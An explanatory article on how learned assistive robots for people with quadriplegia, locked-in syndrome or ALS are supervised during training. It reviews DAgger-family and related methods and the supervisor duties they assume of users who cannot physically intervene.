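# Supervising learned robots when the user cannot physically intervene

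## Users, robots and how robots learn from people

A physically assistive robot helps its user, a person with a disability, with physical tasks such as lifting a cup to the mouth, opening a door or holding a razor to a cheek. Many of the people who could benefit most have quadriplegia or another severe movement impairment, and they sit or lie within the robot's reach while it works. Engineers increasingly train these robots on examples of people doing the task instead of programming each motion. This training usually relies on a supervisor who watches the robot and can correct or stop it. Users often cannot correct or stop the robot by hand, and some cannot do so by voice either.

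### What the user can still move, say and feel

*Stakeholders and Contextual Factors in the Implementation of Assistive Robotic Arms* defines quadriplegia, also called tetraplegia, as the partial or complete loss of movement and sensation in all four limbs and the trunk. Among Americans with a traumatic spinal cord injury since 2015, 47.4% had incomplete tetraplegia and 12.3% had complete tetraplegia, according to the National Spinal Cord Injury Statistical Center's *Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury Demographics at a Glance 2024* (2024).

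How much function a person keeps after a spinal cord injury in the neck depends first on how high the injury is. Clinicians number the segments of the cord from C1, just below the skull, to C8. They also grade how complete the injury is, from A to E. Grade A means no feeling or movement in the lowest segments of the cord, B means some feeling but no movement, C and D mean increasing movement, and E means normal results on examination. The table gives typical outcomes for grades A to C, taken from *Pathophysiology, Classification and Comorbidities after Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury* (Guest, Datta and colleagues, 2022).

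| Level of injury | Breathing and arm movement | Daily life |
|---|---|---|
| C1–C3 | Needs a ventilator, a diaphragm pacemaker or both | Care around the clock; total help with feeding and grooming; can use a power wheelchair |
| C4 | Most likely breathes without constant ventilation | Otherwise much as for C1–C3 |
| C5 | Bends the elbow | May eat and help with grooming using adapted devices; 16–24 hours of care a day |
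| C6 | Also extends the wrist, which helps with grasping | Takes a larger part in dressing and bathing |
| C7–C8 | Also straightens the elbow | Can push a very light wheelchair; care may fall to 8 hours a day |

Speech usually survives a spinal cord injury because the nerves to the face, tongue and larynx leave the brain above the damage, though a breathing tube can interfere with it. Feeling in the face normally survives for the same reason. Feeling below the injury may be absent, so a user may feel a spoon on the lip but not the robot's elbow resting on a forearm. Unfelt contact can still do harm. Guest and colleagues describe autonomic dysreflexia, a life-threatening surge in blood pressure that a painful or irritating stimulus below the injury can trigger in people injured above the middle of the chest. A full bladder is the most likely trigger. The same people may also have spasms that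 move a limb without warning. Their cough may be too weak to clear the airway, which is a serious concern when a robot feeds them.

A stroke in the brain stem can cause locked-in syndrome. In the classical form, the person is awake and aware but cannot speak, and can only blink and move the eyes vertically, as Voity, Lopez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome*. People in this condition may answer questions with one blink for no and two for yes, or spell words by looking at a letter board. In the incomplete form, people keep some other movement, usually in the fingers or toes, according to *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*. In the total form, they cannot move even their eyes. Sources differ on sensation. *Locked-In Syndrome*, a systematic review, lists sensory loss as a feature,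 while the diagnostic criteria in the Swedish study do not mention it, so whoever sets up the robot has to find out what the user can feel.

With amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the user's abilities also change over time. The disease destroys the nerve cells that drive the muscles, and weakness may begin in an arm, a leg or the muscles of speech and swallowing before it spreads. Sensation is typically spared, according to *ALS and Frontotemporal Dysfunction*. However, Veciunca, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Motor Neuron Degeneration*, cite a group of 112 patients in which 26% had pain and 13% had tingling or similar sensations. Median survival is about two to five years from onset. Spittel, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, found that patients at nine German clinics who received a robotic arm had waited a mean of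 230 days for it. A control that suited a patient's hand when the arm was prescribed may no longer suit it by the time the arm arrives.

These conditions usually leave judgement intact. A spinal cord injury does not affect the brain unless the same accident injured the head. In locked-in syndrome the cerebrum is mostly unaffected, though Voity and colleagues report that many patients have lasting difficulty with, for example, problem solving, working memory and impulse control. ALS calls for the most caution because up to half of patients have some cognitive or behavioural change, ranging from barely noticeable to frontotemporal dementia. The sensible default is to treat the user as a competent judge of what the robot is doing to them, and to screen for impairment where the diagnosis gives a reason to.

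### The robots and the tasks

*Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* classifies assistive arms as single-task machines, fixed workstations or wheelchair-mounted arms. The best-known single-task machine is the feeding robot. The user chooses which food comes next, and the robot picks up a morsel, carries it to the user and holds it still for the bite. Engineers built the first feeding robots in the 1970s and 1980s, but of the devices that *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) reviews, only the Neater Eater and Obi are still sold, and neither is widely used. Feeding robots often fail to pick up food or spill it on the way. A wheelchair-mounted arm such as Kinova's JACO can do many jobs, and research systems such as the ADA feeding robot put a fork on this kind of arm. All 14 JACO users whom Spittel and colleagues surveyed had the arm on their wheelchair, and ten used it every day.

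A mobile manipulator carries its arm on a base that drives around the home, so it can fetch things from another room or work beside a bed, where a wheelchair-mounted arm may not reach. A recurring example in this field is Stretch, a slim wheeled robot with a telescoping arm. Its maker, Hello Robot, released the fourth version in May 2026 at $29,950 and has run pilots in which people with severe mobility impairments used a phone app to fetch water, close blinds and feed themselves. According to its *Stretch Assist* page, which invites users and care partners into a pilot programme, the company does not yet sell the robot for individual use. One user quoted there can move only the neck, head and, to a limited extent, shoulders. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) presents a different design, a four-legged robot whose arm the user steers with a joystick at mouth level.

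Some tasks, unlike fetching a cup, require the robot's tool to touch the user. *The Wouse*, by Grice, Lee and colleagues, lists scratching an itch, shaving, wiping, feeding and brushing teeth, which often involve the head and face. Evidence on whether users want a robot to do such tasks is mixed. Before they had the arm, 88% of the German patients wanted it for movements close to the body, such as scratching or putting on glasses, and 71% of those who later reported on their experience used it that way. The power wheelchair users in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* generally thought a robotic arm unsuitable for personal care and close contact, and preferred it for reaching and retrieving. The groups may differ because the German patients had severe loss of arm function and had lived with the device for at least three months. *Physically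 Assistive Robots*, a review of 87 papers by Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2024), found that dressing, bathing and grooming received little research attention relative to how many people need help with them.

### Policies, demonstrations and compounding error

A policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. For a feeding robot, the input might be a camera image, the joint angles and the force on the fork, and the output might be a small movement of the arm. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller converts the action into motor commands, and new measurements inform the next action. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which also take an instruction in words.

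To train a policy, a person first performs the task with the robot, for instance by driving the arm with a controller, while a computer records each observation *o* and the action *a* that the person took. The recording of one performance is called a demonstration. Behaviour cloning then adjusts the policy π so that its output π(*o*) is as close as possible to *a* across all the recorded pairs. The method treats the pairs as independent samples from one fixed source. *InfraVLA* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption does not hold for a moving robot, because each action affects what the robot senses next.

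Suppose that fifty demonstrations show a fork travelling from a plate to a point just in front of a user's lips, all within a narrow corridor of space. When the policy runs on its own, a small error puts the fork a centimetre to the left of that corridor. The camera image now differs a little from anything in the recordings, so the next action is a little worse, and the fork drifts further. Soon it is beside the user's cheek, where no demonstration went, so nothing in the training data determines whether the policy will pull back, stop or press on. This effect is called compounding error, and *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes it in automated driving, where small mistakes carry the vehicle away from the states that the expert visited and the predictions can then degrade rapidly.

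In the worst case, a policy never finds its way back to the corridor after its first error, so every step from that error to the end of the task is bad. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is in the corridor, the expected number of bad steps in a task of *T* steps is roughly ε*T*²/2, as long as ε*T* is small. With an error probability of one in a thousand, that is about five bad steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many for twice the length. A policy that recovered from each error at once would average 0.1 and 0.2 bad steps on the same tasks. Real policies fall somewhere between these cases, and further training aims to move them towards immediate recovery.

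Human correction became the standard remedy because a person who sees the fork stray from the demonstrated paths can steer it back, and recording the correction provides examples from positions the demonstrations missed. Methods such as DAgger and HG-DAgger turned this idea into a training procedure, and recent work such as *OopsieRecover* (2026) still trains robots on takeovers, in which a human takes control from the policy and steers the robot.

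### The supervisor and the person within reach

A human takeover corrects the robot's immediate error, for example by moving a fork away from the user's cheek, and provides data for training the next version of the policy. New observations can change a policy's next action, but the policy itself stays the same until someone retrains it, so only the immediate correction protects the user on the day of the error. Gao and colleagues accordingly count human takeover among the safety mechanisms for physical robots.

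These methods assume a supervisor who can see the fork drift and has working hands on a controller. The person within the robot's reach may see the drift sooner, and has more at stake, but may have no fast way to act on it. Work on assistive technology often makes the same assumption. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) review systems in which person and machine share control, many of them for people with severe motor impairments. They treat the human as a team leader who monitors the system and intervenes in time to override it. A deployer needs to establish whether the particular user can do so.

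Published trials seldom show how well people who cannot physically intervene can supervise a robot on their own. Half of the papers that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed included no participants with disabilities, and most evaluations of finished systems had none. When disabled people do take part in a laboratory or clinic, trained observers are typically present. Grice and colleagues note that this removes the immediate need for a stop control that the user can reach, but the need returns when no observers are present.

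All 14 of the German JACO users said they felt safe with the arm, but they had to be able to operate it themselves to qualify for one, so their answers are weak evidence about an arm that acts on a learned policy. The results in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) are more reassuring. A man with a complete C5 injury steered a Stretch 3 in his own home over twelve days, using electrical signals from his forearm muscles. Unintended motions were rare and usually small, and he corrected them easily. However, he directed most of the motion himself, and a researcher retrained the software that read his signals, typically twice a day. The study shows that a person with quadriplegia can steer a robot well with the right interface and support, but it did not test whether he could catch a policy's mistake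 near his face.

People who can move freely protect themselves from a robot by stopping it, steering it, or moving away from it. Stopping takes the least physical ability, since one reliable signal is enough. The usual stop control is a large hand-operated button, which many users cannot press. A user who can speak may call out instead, but perhaps not while a feeding robot has a spoon in their mouth. Henry Evans, who co-wrote *The Wouse*, lost his speech and the use of all four limbs after a brain stem stroke, but he can still wince on purpose, which could serve as a stop signal.

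Steering takes much more input than signalling that something is wrong, because the user also has to indicate where the arm should go. Users with quadriplegia commonly rely on mouth-operated joysticks or on sip-and-puff devices, which read breaths through a straw. As Yang and colleagues point out, most such control schemes translate one or two dimensions of input into movements of a robot's many joints. This raises both the mental effort and the chance of error. An arm in front of the user's face may also hide the screen or block the sensor that tracks the head, just when the user most needs both.

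Moving away is the response that takes people the least thought. They lean back, turn their head or push the robot arm aside. Someone with a high spinal cord injury may only be able to turn their head. A power wheelchair does not help much if the robot arm is bolted to it, since the arm comes along, and a user in bed has nowhere to go. Better interfaces can restore the ability to stop the robot, and some of the ability to steer it, but not the ability to flinch away. The robot therefore has to withdraw on its own, or touch the user so lightly that staying in place does no harm.

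## Listing what a learning method expects of its human supervisor

A user who cannot move out of the way depends on the robot or another person to keep a bad movement from reaching them. How much a human supervisor must do varies with the method that trained the policy, and papers on robot learning rarely list these duties in one place. Someone judging a robot can collect them from the algorithm, the rule that decides who controls the robot at each moment, the description of the equipment and the account of which recordings were used in training. For each action the supervisor has to take, they can then work out what would happen if it came ten seconds late or not at all.

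The algorithm needs the most careful reading because it reduces the human to a symbol. Papers in this field usually call the human the expert and the policy in training the novice, and they write the expert as a function that returns the right action for any state. This function leaves out the human's reaction time and any need to use their hands.

### DAgger: labelling without control

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy for compounding error. A human first performs the task, and behaviour cloning trains an initial policy on the recordings. Then, at each time step, the computer carries out the human's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise. Either way, the human labels every state visited with the action they would have chosen. The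 computer adds these labelled states to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection and starts another round. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The mixing probability β starts at 1, so the human has full control in the first round. It can then shrink by a constant factor, for instance 1, 0.5, 0.25, or drop straight to 0. The theory only requires that its average over the rounds tends to 0, and Ross and colleagues found that the immediate drop often works best.

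The human labels states without steering because the policy's mistakes take the fork to places that demonstrations miss, and the labels show what to do there. The extra mistakes of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task length *T*, but DAgger's guarantee limits them to roughly *u*ε*T*, where ε is the error rate on the states that the policies visited. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. It is a small constant when the expert can recover within a few steps, as when a feeding robot's fork has drifted through empty air. If the expert cannot recover, as when the fork has struck an eye, *u* may grow as large as *T*, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

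In one of the original DAgger experiments, a human moved a joystick to show how a kart in a racing game should turn. Behavioral cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were too alike to teach recovery. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. From the second lap on, the learned policy had full control (β = 0), and the joystick had no effect on the kart. Nobody had to foresee or prevent falls, because the game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. In a second game, the "expert" was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A feeding robot trained the way the kart was would give full control to its least competent policies, so developers would have to put a mannequin in the user's place.

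People can also label recordings after the run. That might suit a user whose input is slow, because the robot isn't moving a fork while they think. However, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that people find it hard to tell which action is correct in an unfamiliar state unless they can interact with the robot directly. Labelling afterwards also doesn't protect anyone during the run.

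### HG-DAgger: the human decides when

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, objected to DAgger because it disrupts how people steer. A driver turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. If the car obeys the wheel on only some time steps, it seems to respond late, and if it never obeys, the driver gets no feedback. People who sense that they have lost authority tend to overcorrect, much as pilots can set an aircraft oscillating with a series of corrections. The policy then learns from worse labels.

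Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, gives the human sole control from the moment they take it until they hand it back. Let *x* be the state as the human perceives it and *o* the observation that reaches the policy. The human regards some states as safe, and Kelly and colleagues call these the permitted set. The gate *g*(*x*) equals 0 while *x* lies inside that set and 1 when it lies outside. At each time step the robot carries out the action

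*g*(*x*) · *H*(*x*) + (1 − *g*(*x*)) · π(*o*),

where *H*(*x*) is the human's action and π(*o*) the policy's. Because *g* is always 0 or 1, the rule selects one of the two actions and never blends them.

The supervisor acts as the gate, so nobody programs *g* or writes down the permitted set. In the formula, *g* becomes 1 the instant the state leaves the permitted set, but in practice it does so only after a person has seen the trouble, decided that it is serious and turned the wheel. The computer keeps new training data only from the stretches with *g* = 1, as pairs of an observation and the human's action during a recovery, and discards whatever the policy did by itself. It then adds the new pairs to the earlier data and retrains the policy.

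HG-DAgger also yields a measure of risk. The policy is an ensemble of neural networks whose outputs tend to agree where training data are plentiful and differ where they are sparse. "Doubt" expresses this disagreement as one number, the square root of the sum of the squared variances of the action's components across the networks (the ℓ₂ norm of the covariance matrix's main diagonal). Each time the human takes over, the computer logs the doubt. The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the log, so after 40 takeovers it would be the mean of the last ten. Kelly and colleagues left out the earlier takeovers because those corrected weaker policies that differed from the final one. States with doubt no higher than τ make up the estimated permitted set. The calculation relies on takeovers to show where danger begins, so a supervisor who habitually reacts late would distort the threshold.

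In a 2018 driving experiment, Kelly and colleagues compared behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger. The car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. All three methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human labels and added 2,000 labels in each of five further rounds, except that HG-DAgger's last round yielded fewer because by then its policy mostly drove safely.

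The researchers tested τ by starting a simulated car from states inside and outside the estimated permitted set. The car collided about once every 1,650 metres when it started inside the set and once every 130 metres when it started outside (0.607 × 10⁻³ and 7.533 × 10⁻³ collisions per metre). It also left the road about 20 times as often when it started outside. The threshold therefore separated safer states from riskier ones in this simulator, although the car still had collisions after starting from states counted as safe.

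In tests on a real car across five obstacle layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. The published rates imply that the DAgger and cloned policies each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference of one collision could easily be chance.

HG-DAgger's test car carried a safety driver, who monitored it at all times, and an expert, who had a second steering wheel and set of pedals. The expert took control by turning that wheel and handed control back by pressing a button. The obstacle cars were simulated, so hitting one could not hurt anyone, but real safety still depended on the safety driver. The algorithm includes only one human, and the safety driver appears only in the description of the equipment. If a deployer copies the algorithm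 into a home and relies on the user to supervise, there is no safety driver, and the user cannot physically take control as the expert did.

### Robot-gated methods

A human-gated method needs someone to watch the robot all the time. In a robot-gated method, a program decides when to request a human, who can do something else in between. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes the difference in terms of the information available to each gate. A human deciding whether to intervene can compare the robot's proposed action with the one they would prefer. The program has to decide without knowing the human's preference, because nobody is there to supply it.

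*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) is labelled robot-gated but does not meet that description. It lets the policy act only if the variance across its ensemble is low and its average action is close to the expert's. Otherwise, the expert acts. The variance test assumes that experts avoid danger, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be near it. The comparison of actions requires the expert's choice at the moment of decision. In the paper's pendulum experiment, the expert was a control law, which can supply an action at every step. A person in that role would have to steer throughout, mostly without effect, which is the same labelling job that DAgger requires. SafeDAgger, an earlier method, reduces this work by training a second network to predict when the policy and expert would disagree.

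ThriftyDAgger, the method of Hoque and colleagues, asks the human to take over only when a state is novel or risky. Novelty is again the variance across an ensemble. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the chance that the policy will complete the task from that state. The method needs the risk measure because some familiar states leave little room for error. One of the paper's examples is an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. Every demonstration passes through that point, so novelty alone would not trigger a request. The method returns control to the policy when the human's actions closely match the policy's and the risk has fallen below a stricter limit.

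With ThriftyDAgger, the developer chooses what share of time steps may trigger a request for help, such as 1%. The program then sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. The alarm therefore depends on how often a human is willing to help. If 5% of a feeding robot's states were dangerous, a 1% limit could leave many of them without a request.

Delay enters the method only as a cost to the human. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

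*B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*),

where *C* is the expected number of switches to human control in an attempt, *L* the time that switching takes in both directions and *I* the number of actions the human then performs. Suppose that a correction takes 20 time steps. An operator who switches in 2 steps has a burden of 22 per request, while one who needs 200 steps to reach the controls has a burden of 220. The formula contains nothing for what the robot does to its surroundings in those 200 steps. In the authors' study with ten participants, each supervising three simulated robots, robots stood idle for a mean of 26 time steps under ThriftyDAgger. A robot that threads rings onto pegs can wait. A robot with a fork between someone's teeth needs a safe way to wait.

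The results also show how much the human contributes. On the simulated peg task, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts with human help. The HG-DAgger policy succeeded in 57 of 100 alone and in all 20 with help. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. Only the success rates without help apply when neither the user nor anyone else can take over.

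A robot gate can also fail to request help when a human would step in. Cai and colleagues describe a simulated drive in which the car ahead suddenly turned right. A human judged that the policy needed correcting, but the ensemble's variance did not trigger a request. At another point, the variance triggered a request on a curve that the human thought the policy could handle. Their method trains a program to predict when a human would step in, and it lowered takeover cost by 40% compared with ThriftyDAgger. Training starts with some runs under a human gate, so someone still has to watch continuously at first.

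Most robot-gated methods spare the human from watching the robot, but *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) aims to spare the human from steering it. After a single human demonstration, a conventional program performs most of the movements that the policy learns from. This program alone takes over from the policy near the target object, where precision matters most. The method cut the human's operating work by a factor of nine to ten, but a person still monitors every run and steps in when the task is about to fail. For a user with a high spinal cord injury, this removes much of the routine steering, but the user must still handle emergencies.

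### Takeovers in current reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy based on the results of its own attempts, so the policy can outperform its demonstrations. Unrestricted trial and error is impractical on real robots. According to *BEE* (2026), this makes human corrections indispensable. Laboratories therefore combine reinforcement learning with human takeovers.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, to folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. The robot attempts the task, and an expert teleoperator watches some of the attempts and can take over. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these marks to estimate how many steps remain until success, and the computer uses the estimates to label each action as an improvement or not. The policy then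 trains on all the data, with that label as an extra input. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour, and one policy made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

RECAP labels every human correction as an improvement, whatever the second network estimates. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if human experts always correct well, but they add that intervening is "a disruptive event" and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. One advantage for a deployer is that the policy changes only between batches of attempts, as Gao and colleagues note, so someone can test each new version before it runs.

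*ROVE* (2026) describes a takeover procedure at XPENG Robotics, a humanoid robot developer, that requires two people. A supervisor watches for trouble and pauses the policy. A motion-capture operator wearing a virtual-reality headset then matches the robot's pose with their own body and hands. Once the operator is ready, the supervisor switches the robot to human control, and a filter smooths the first commands so the joints do not jerk. Even skilled operators may then hesitate, pull a hand back or need time to adapt. Before training, the researchers cut the pause out of the recordings, so the training data do not show how long the robot stood waiting, which would matter if its hand were at a user's face.

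On this robot, HG-DAgger's policy scored lower on both test tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly, as the operators had. The *ROVE* method learns which parts of a correction made progress and favours those. Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster.

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about HG-DAgger in *I3L*, where it had the highest final success rate of the correction methods they compared in simulation over four rounds. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the quality of the corrections. Their operators hold motorised copies of the robot's arms that follow the policy's movements, so their hands are already in the right position when they touch the grip to take control. Letting go returns control to the policy. The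 corrections were even cleaner in the simulated comparison, because a person chose only when to intervene and when to return control to the policy, while a motion-planning script produced the movement. This arrangement is promising for a user with one reliable switch, who could make both choices without steering the robot. It would need a planner that can be trusted to move the robot safely near a person's face.

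Across the eight tasks that Ai and colleagues studied, time under human control fell by 72% over the four rounds, and every final policy succeeded in at least 90% of attempts. The operators had less to correct but still had to watch every attempt with their hands within reach of the grips. Gao and colleagues recommend that evaluations report the rate of human intervention and the number of safety incidents. A deployer should also ask how many hours someone spent watching, since a robot with a low intervention rate may still have been under constant supervision.

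Training data may also leave out the takeovers that failed. According to *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), operators step in when the robot stalls, errs or becomes unsafe, but training under HG-DAgger keeps only corrections from episodes that ended in success, so it excludes takeovers that came too late to save the task. *BEE* makes more allowance for human inconsistency. Its policy stays close to the human along dimensions of movement where corrections agree, and has more freedom where they vary. It averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for the better of two rival methods, but like HG-DAgger it needs a person who can make corrections.

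### The six jobs

Under these methods, a human may have up to six jobs while the robot is running: noticing that something is going wrong, judging whether it matters, taking control, steering the robot to safety, handing control back, and staying physically safe throughout. The human may also have to demonstrate the task, label recordings and mark attempts as successes, but this work can wait until the robot has stopped.

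Noticing requires a clear view and steady attention. A user with a C3 injury can usually notice trouble near the face if the robot's arm does not block their view, but may miss contact below the injury. Judging includes deciding to leave the robot alone, as when the human in Cai and colleagues' example trusted the policy on a curve. The user may judge better than anyone else because they know what hurts and when they are about to cough.

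In these experiments, the supervisor took control by turning a wheel or touching a grip. A user with a C3 injury can do neither, but may be able to signal with the head, mouth, voice or eyes. A stop signal takes control away from the policy without giving it to anyone, and steering to safety with a mouth-operated joystick is slow. Returning control to the policy takes a single signal, and a delay usually does little harm if the robot is in a safe state. However, the user has to judge whether the policy can continue successfully from that state.

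The supervisor's tasks don't include physical safety in any of the algorithms here, because the experimental set-up took care of it. The human sat at a keyboard, wore a headset or had a safety driver in the same car, whereas a user within reach of the robot's arm has no such protection.

The table shows who does each job under each method. The last row gives ratings for a user with a C3 injury who thinks clearly, sees well and has a working control operated by head, mouth, voice or eyes. The ratings are inferences from what such an injury typically leaves intact, so a deployer has to check them against the actual user.

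| Method | Notice | Judge | Seize control | Steer to safety | Hand back | Stay physically safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Nobody | Human, by labelling every state | Chance (β) | Human, when chance allows | Chance (β) | Video game, no danger |
| HG-DAgger | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Safety driver and simulated obstacles |
| EnsembleDAgger | Program | Program, using the expert's action | Program | Expert | Program, using the expert's action | Simulation, no danger |
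| ThriftyDAgger | Program | Program | Program | Human | Program, using the human's action | Human at a keyboard or console |
| RECAP | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human at teleoperation controls |
| *ROVE* | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor | Second operator | Nobody; the operator finishes the task | Operator in a headset |
| **User with a C3 injury** | Can, if the arm is in view; cannot feel contact on numb skin | Can | Slowly; cannot by hand | Slowly; cannot in an emergency | Slowly | Cannot |

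## Reading late, coarse and missing corrections

A user who signals slowly and cannot steer the robot still produces training data through late stops and long stretches without any signal. Methods designed for a quick supervisor can mislabel both, so the robot may keep repeating the movements the user was trying to stop.

### Silence counted as approval

Unlike HG-DAgger, some human-gated methods also learn from the periods between takeovers. They assume that a supervisor who leaves the robot alone is satisfied with its behavior. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption explicit. In its model, the supervisor considers some state-action pairs good enough, lets the robot continue while it stays within them, and takes over as soon as it leaves them.

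Their method, EIL, sorts each run into three sets of examples. The robot's early steps count as good enough, its last steps before a takeover count as bad, and the supervisor's own actions are there to copy. A learned function *Q*(*s*, *a*) assigns a cost to each action *a* in state *s*, and training pushes it towards three conditions:

- *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* for good-enough steps, where *B* is a fixed threshold
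- *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* for bad steps
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) where *a* is the supervisor's action and *a*′ is any other

The policy then picks the action with the lowest cost.

When a supervisor reacts quickly, the stretches without intervention are useful evidence. Spencer and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger needed fewer human-controlled steps than EIL to stop the car colliding (223 against 311), but the car weaved. Its steering scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 under EIL and 0.0114 for a human driver. The takeovers were mostly abrupt recoveries, while the stretches without intervention included examples of smooth driving.

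The researchers labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They chose 15 because the car planned 15 steps ahead, which was usually much longer than the human's reaction time. A user who needs several seconds to signal may take longer than 15 steps to react. In one of their simulations, a supervisor who tolerated too much almost never intervened, and the car failed to learn. In another, an inconsistent supervisor left some bad states labelled as good, which limited the car's performance. A slow user could leave much the same recordings without being too tolerant or inconsistent.

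Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply the mathematics for telling these kinds of silence apart. They treat any human signal as a choice *c* from a set of options *C*, made by someone who tends to prefer the option with the higher reward *r*:

*P*(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β*r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β*r*(*c*′)), summed over every option *c*′ in *C*.

Here β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. With an off switch, the person can either press it, which keeps the robot where it is, or do nothing, which lets it carry on. Doing nothing is therefore evidence that carrying on was better. But if the person could not have pressed the switch in time, *C* contains only one option, so the fraction equals 1 for every possible *r* and doing nothing is no evidence. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead to wrong conclusions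 about the reward.

Suppose a movement is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. With β = 1, suppose also that stopping is 2 units better than carrying on if the movement is harmful, and 2 units worse if it is harmless. Silence from a user who could have stopped the robot raises the probability that the movement is harmless from 50% to 88%. If the user can signal in time on only one occasion in five, silence raises it to just 54%. A training program that uses the 88% figure for the second user will rate many movements as safe that nobody approved.

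### Learning from late takeovers

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, make lateness part of the learning problem. In their model, the supervisor adds up the robot's errors over the last *w* time steps and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold α:

Σ *c*\*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) > α, summed from step *t* − *w* to step *t*.

The function *c*\* is the supervisor's own sense of how bad each action is. An attentive supervisor has a low α, and a distracted or trusting one has a higher α and takes over later. A single error larger than α triggers a takeover at once. This model treats delay as a kind of tolerance, which suits a distracted driver better than a user with quadriplegia, who may object to the first small error and still need four seconds to signal it.

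In the method Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the supervisor rates how late each takeover was. A rating of 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake, and 2 means it had made a serious one, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps. A rating of 3 means the robot would have failed without immediate action, and 4 means the takeover came too late. The supervisor can give these ratings after all the runs are over.

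A program then learns a cost function from pairs of driving segments. It assumes that a segment ending in a takeover has a higher cost than one that does not, provided that the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the takeover segment. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the total learned costs of the two segments, the model gives the first a probability of e^*K*₁ / (e^*K*₁ + e^*K*₂) of being worse. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons, so nobody has to identify which step was at fault. The program also adds random noise to expert actions and learns to assign each altered action a cost based on the size of the noise. The final policy copies human actions where they are available and avoids high-cost actions everywhere.

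People supervised a simulated car in three traffic scenes. The table shows the share of test runs that ended with the car in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

| Scene | HG-DAgger, no correction for delay | EIL, no correction for delay | LfDI, corrected for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

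On the highway, the EIL policy drove fastest and failed every time. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the supervisor approves whenever they don't take over, which produced over-optimistic costs when takeovers were late. Labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad also worked poorly, because some of those steps were sound driving. The benefit of LfDI was large on the highway, where the researchers had collected more than 2,200 takeovers, but at the intersection it was little more than the variation between results. The benefit also depended on the ratings, since the failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers replaced them with the delay they had asked the supervisor to aim for.

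The researchers tested the effect of delay more cleanly on a simulated humanoid. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with different delays, and the policy trained on high-delay data failed about three times as often as the one trained on low-delay data. A program supplied these corrections because the humanoid was too hard for people to control. Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI only in these driving and humanoid simulations, not with disabled users or with a robot near anyone's body.

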